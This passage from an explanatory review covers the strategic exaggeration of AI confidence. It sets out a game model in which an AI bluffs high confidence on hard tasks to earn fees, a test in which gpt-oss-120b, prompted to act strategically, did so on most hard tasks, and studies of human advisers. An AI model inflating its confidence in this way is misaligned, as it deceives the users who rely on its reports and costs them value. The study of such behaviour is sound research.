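| User's gain from doing the task alone | 50 cents | 50 cents |

The user should delegate when the AI's chance of success is above

$$\rho^*=1-\frac{e-c}{r}=1-\frac{0.50-0.10}{1.00}=0.60$$

where *r* is the value of a finished task, *e* the user's effort and *c* the fee. Only the AI knows whether a task is easy or hard for it. It can report either high confidence (85%) or low confidence (15%), and the user decides after seeing the report.

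The user doesn't know whether the AI is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest AI always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees. A more able AI finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. A single report can change the user's beliefs about honesty and ability in opposite directions. For example, a low report makes the AI look more honest but less able.

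The user learns whether the AI would have succeeded only by delegating, which is closer to everyday use than the dot experiment was.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic AI will not always report honestly in a two-round version of the game. If the user believed that all AIs report honestly, they would assume that every report of high confidence came from an easy task. Even easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so the user would attribute a failure to bad luck. A strategic AI could therefore report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. But the user's belief would then be wrong, so honest reporting cannot last.

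The proof assumes that, in the last round, the two sides do not settle on an outcome that leaves both worse off than they could be. It also assumes that the user thinks only about the current task and never delegates just to learn about the AI.

How much a strategic AI exaggerates depends on its reputation and on how much it values the first fee compared with the second. Arghal and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reputation by what would happen to the user's trust if every strategic AI always reported high confidence. In the table, a "bluff" is a report of high confidence on a hard task.

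| Reputation | User's trust after delegating on a high report | Share of total weight on the first fee needed for the AI to bluff on every hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Survives even a failure | Any |
| Fragile | Survives a success but not a failure | More than 46% |
| Exposed | Ends whatever the outcome | More than 50% |

With less weight on the first fee, an AI with a fragile or exposed reputation bluffs on some hard tasks but not all.

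Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is honest and a 50% chance that it is more able. If every strategic AI always reports high confidence, two thirds of high-confidence reports come from easy tasks. The chance of success after such a report is then about 62%, just enough for the user to delegate, but one failure would end the user's trust.

Now suppose the AI faces a hard task. If it bluffs, it earns 10 cents now and has a 15% chance of succeeding and earning another 10 cents in the second round. If it reports low confidence, it earns nothing now, but the user concludes that it is honest and pays it 10 cents in the second round. With weight *w* on the first round, the two choices are worth

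$$\text{bluff}=10w+1.5(1-w),\qquad \text{honest report}=10(1-w)$$

The last column of the next table shows what a bluff is worth if the user instead starts out 90% sure that the AI is honest. The AI's reputation then survives a failed bluff, so it earns both fees either way.

| Weight on the first round | Honest report | Bluff, fragile reputation | Bluff, robust reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 cents | 5.75 cents | 10 cents |
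| 25% | 7.5 cents | 3.6 cents | 10 cents |

An AI that cares mostly about the future has a reason not to exaggerate its confidence, but only while its reputation is fragile. Once it has a good reputation for honesty, exaggerating is safer because users blame its failures on luck.

The paper's formulas imply that even an AI that puts only 25% of the weight on the first round would bluff on about 65% of hard tasks, despite its fragile reputation. If strategic AIs bluffed less often, a low report would be weaker evidence of honesty but would still suggest low ability. The user would then not delegate in the second round, so the AI would gain nothing by reporting honestly.

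The AI can also gain by reporting low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of AIs are honest. Such a user may treat low confidence as a better sign than high confidence.

### A language model in the AI's place

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (released in 2025), play the AI's part. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, so any exaggeration could not come from the model misjudging its own ability. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, and collected about 4,000 reports.

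The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. It also did so on 98% of the easy ones, so it almost never understated its confidence. In situations where the theory predicts that the model will always bluff, by reporting high confidence on a hard task, it did so 72% of the time. It may have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. The payoffs it wrote down implied only a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, in situations where the user always would.

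The experiment shows what such a model may do when it has a reason and permission to exaggerate, so the 56% figure does not show that the model would exaggerate without prompting. The instructions told it that it was "strategic", that its report need not match the truth, and that it should maximize its payoff. The share of hard tasks on which it bluffed also depended heavily on the wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions of the instructions.

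In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. It answered each question once with no mention of the game and once as part of the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
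| Share right when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher confidence. The researchers could not establish why the answers got worse. They tried shortening the instructions, allowing longer responses and removing the request to reason about the user, but the answers were still worse each time.

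For repeated use, it matters more that the model's confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 100%. Multiples of ten made up 94% of its reports, compared with 10% when it answered plainly. Users could learn to subtract 19 points from its confidence, but that would not show them which of the answers marked 100% were doubtful.

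### What exaggeration costs the user

The researchers used the bluffing rates from the first test to calculate how much a user would lose over two rounds. In all of these tests, the user was a formula rather than a person. It updates its beliefs perfectly and delegates whenever delegating has the higher expected payoff for the current task. The researchers also assumed that a strategic AI always reports high confidence in the second round, since they had measured only the first.

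With an honest AI, the user gains by delegating the easy tasks and doing the hard ones alone. If the AI sometimes bluffed, a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of that gain. About 48% of the gain, or 71% of the loss, would be lost even if the user knew exactly how often the AI bluffed. A user who knew the AI's habits and had accurate beliefs about how many AIs were honest and able could recover the other 20% of the gain.

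An example shows why knowing about the exaggeration helps so little. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and a strategic AI bluffs at the rates the researchers measured. About 64% of its high reports then come from easy tasks, so a high report means a 59.6% chance of success. Delegating would earn 49.6 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for doing the task alone. A fully informed user would stop delegating and lose the whole benefit of the AI, which would average 12.5 cents per task if its reports were honest.

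The result depends on ability, as it probably did in the earlier experiments with people. If every AI were strategic, a user who believed all the reports would still be better off with AI than without it, as long as more than 64% of AIs were the more able kind. Above 73%, this trusting user would do better than one who knew about the bluffing but underestimated how many AIs were able. Participants in the city experiment by Li and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when they rejected more of their AI's right answers after learning that it was overconfident.

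These percentages depend on the payoffs and on the assumption that the user reasons far better than people do. Real users might learn more slowly and lose more. They might also give up on the AI after failures when, according to the formula, they should keep using it.

### Human advisers who hold back

Experiments with people support the idea that a reputation can restrain exaggeration. In an investment game in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), 690 people played in groups of five investors and one adviser. Each investor could keep 7 points or invest them. Those who invested each earned one point for every person who invested, plus the quality of the project, which ranged from 0 to 5. If all five invested in a project of quality 1, each would get 6 points, one fewer than if they had kept their points.

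The adviser saw an estimate of the project's quality, usually 80% accurate, and recommended whether to invest. Unless the quality was 0, the adviser earned 10 points if everyone invested and 2 points otherwise. The adviser therefore had a short-term reason to recommend projects of quality 1, even though these were bad for the investors. After each round, everyone learned the true quality.

Over 20 rounds, only 14% of the 84 advisers in the four main versions consistently recommended investing whenever it would pay them in the short term. Another 29% recommended only projects that would not lose investors money if everyone invested, and 24% were even more cautious. The rest followed no clear rule.

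Advisers who held back by using the investor-friendly rule also tended to earn more. In groups that had invested little before they had an adviser, they were more than twice as likely as other advisers to earn more than the median adviser in the last ten rounds. But advisers chose their own rules, so those who held back may have been better at the game in other ways.

Cooper and colleagues later added a version that avoids this problem and comes closer to an inflated AI display. A computer recommended investing unless its estimate was 0, the rule that serves the adviser best in a single round. Investors knew the computer followed a fixed rule, but not which one. They earned significantly less than investors with human advisers. The rule earned the adviser no more than human advisers made, so exaggeration brought no gain once people could see the results. The comparison with AI is still loose,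 because the computer gave recommendations without confidence figures and investors also had to guess what the rest of their group would do.

Raising the accuracy of the estimate that advisers saw from 80% to 90% significantly increased earnings for both investors and advisers. Showing investors that estimate afterwards did not significantly increase earnings for either group, even though it would expose any deception.

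### When being right looks like being honest

Reputation can restrain exaggeration only if people can tell when someone has exaggerated. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found that people are poor at this. In each of 64 rounds, a reporter saw the colour of a ball's shell and told an evaluator what it was. The true answer was the colour of the ball's hidden core. For half of the reporters, the shell always matched the core, and for the others the shell's colour gave no information about the core's. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the reporter was well informed. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher.

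Reporters who saw an orange shell could falsely say it was blue. When 80% of the cores were blue, an orange shell still had a blue core 57% of the time, so lying was tempting, and reporters chose to be truthful 37% of the time. When 60% of the cores were blue, an orange shell had a blue core only 33% of the time, so honesty could be the better choice, and reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time.

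Evaluators reacted more strongly to whether a blue report was right when false blue reports were more common, although they should have learned less from a correct one. Their estimates after right and wrong blue reports differed by 26 points when 80% of the cores were blue and by 19 points when 60% were. Meloso and colleagues show that people would behave this way if they took a correct report as a sign of honesty and an incorrect one as a sign of lying.

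AI users who make the same mistake would believe a usually accurate AI's confidence figures were honest, even if they were inflated. An adjusted display would then keep its influence for longer. The same mistake would also make users too suspicious of a calibrated AI after an unlucky run of errors. However, evaluators met a different reporter each round, whereas someone who uses the same AI every day has a better chance of learning its habits.

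### Rewarding people for checking

Users' incentives matter as well as the AI's. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that displayed confidence is a signal in a repeated game, because it gradually shapes when people accept an AI's answer and when they spend resources checking it. On their view, the effect of displayed confidence depends partly on what happens to users after they act on it.

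Arghal and colleagues ran a pilot study with 180 people. They report that adding feedback on each answer and a scoring rule for users led people to check more often and roughly halved their blind acceptance of wrong answers. The pilot kept the AI's way of reporting confidence fixed, so it did not test whether inflating confidence is advantageous. The results suggest that an inflated display would influence people less when they see outcomes and have a reason to check. Feedback and scoring were added together, so the pilot does not show how much each contributed.

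### An experiment that would settle the question

The rain and loan experiments by Nizri and colleagues come close to a direct test, but they were short and did not measure whether decisions improved. The dot experiment was longer, but its participants had no opinion of their own that an inflated display could help them overcome.

A decisive experiment would need to last much longer. Applying the calculation used for the city displays to the inflation in the table above, a user would need about 30 outcomes to discover that answers marked 80% are right only 60% of the time, and about 90 to discover that answers marked 96% are right 90% of the time. Since answers are spread over many confidence levels, participants should answer several hundred questions over a few weeks.

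They would give their own answer first, see the AI's answer and confidence, and then make a final choice. The researchers would assign them at random to a calibrated or an inflated display, with the confidence shown either to the nearest percent or in a few coarse steps. This would separate the effect of exaggeration, which people can learn to undo, from the effect of lost detail, which they cannot. The most informative comparison would be between the two detailed displays near the end of the study:

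| Decisions with the inflated display | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Still better than with the calibrated one | People correct too little, so some of the benefit lasts |
| About the same | People have learned to undo the inflation |
| Worse | People have come to distrust the AI's answers as well as its figures |

Half of the participants in each group would see every outcome, and the other half would see only the outcomes of AI answers they had accepted. The second condition is closer to ordinary use and might let people underrate the AI for much longer. Participants should also be free to stop using the AI, because a display that improves decisions is of little use if it makes people quit.

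In the final week, everyone would see the calibrated display without being told of the change. People who had learned to read 92% as 80% might then discount accurate figures too. If so, a developer who inflates confidence and later corrects it would leave experienced users worse off for a time.

The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose people's underlying accuracy typically varies by about 6 points and each person answers 100 questions in the stage that the researchers compare. Detecting a 3-point difference between two displays would then take about 95 people per group. Detecting the 1.7-point difference that Vodrahalli and colleagues found on the city task in the UK would take about 290 per group.
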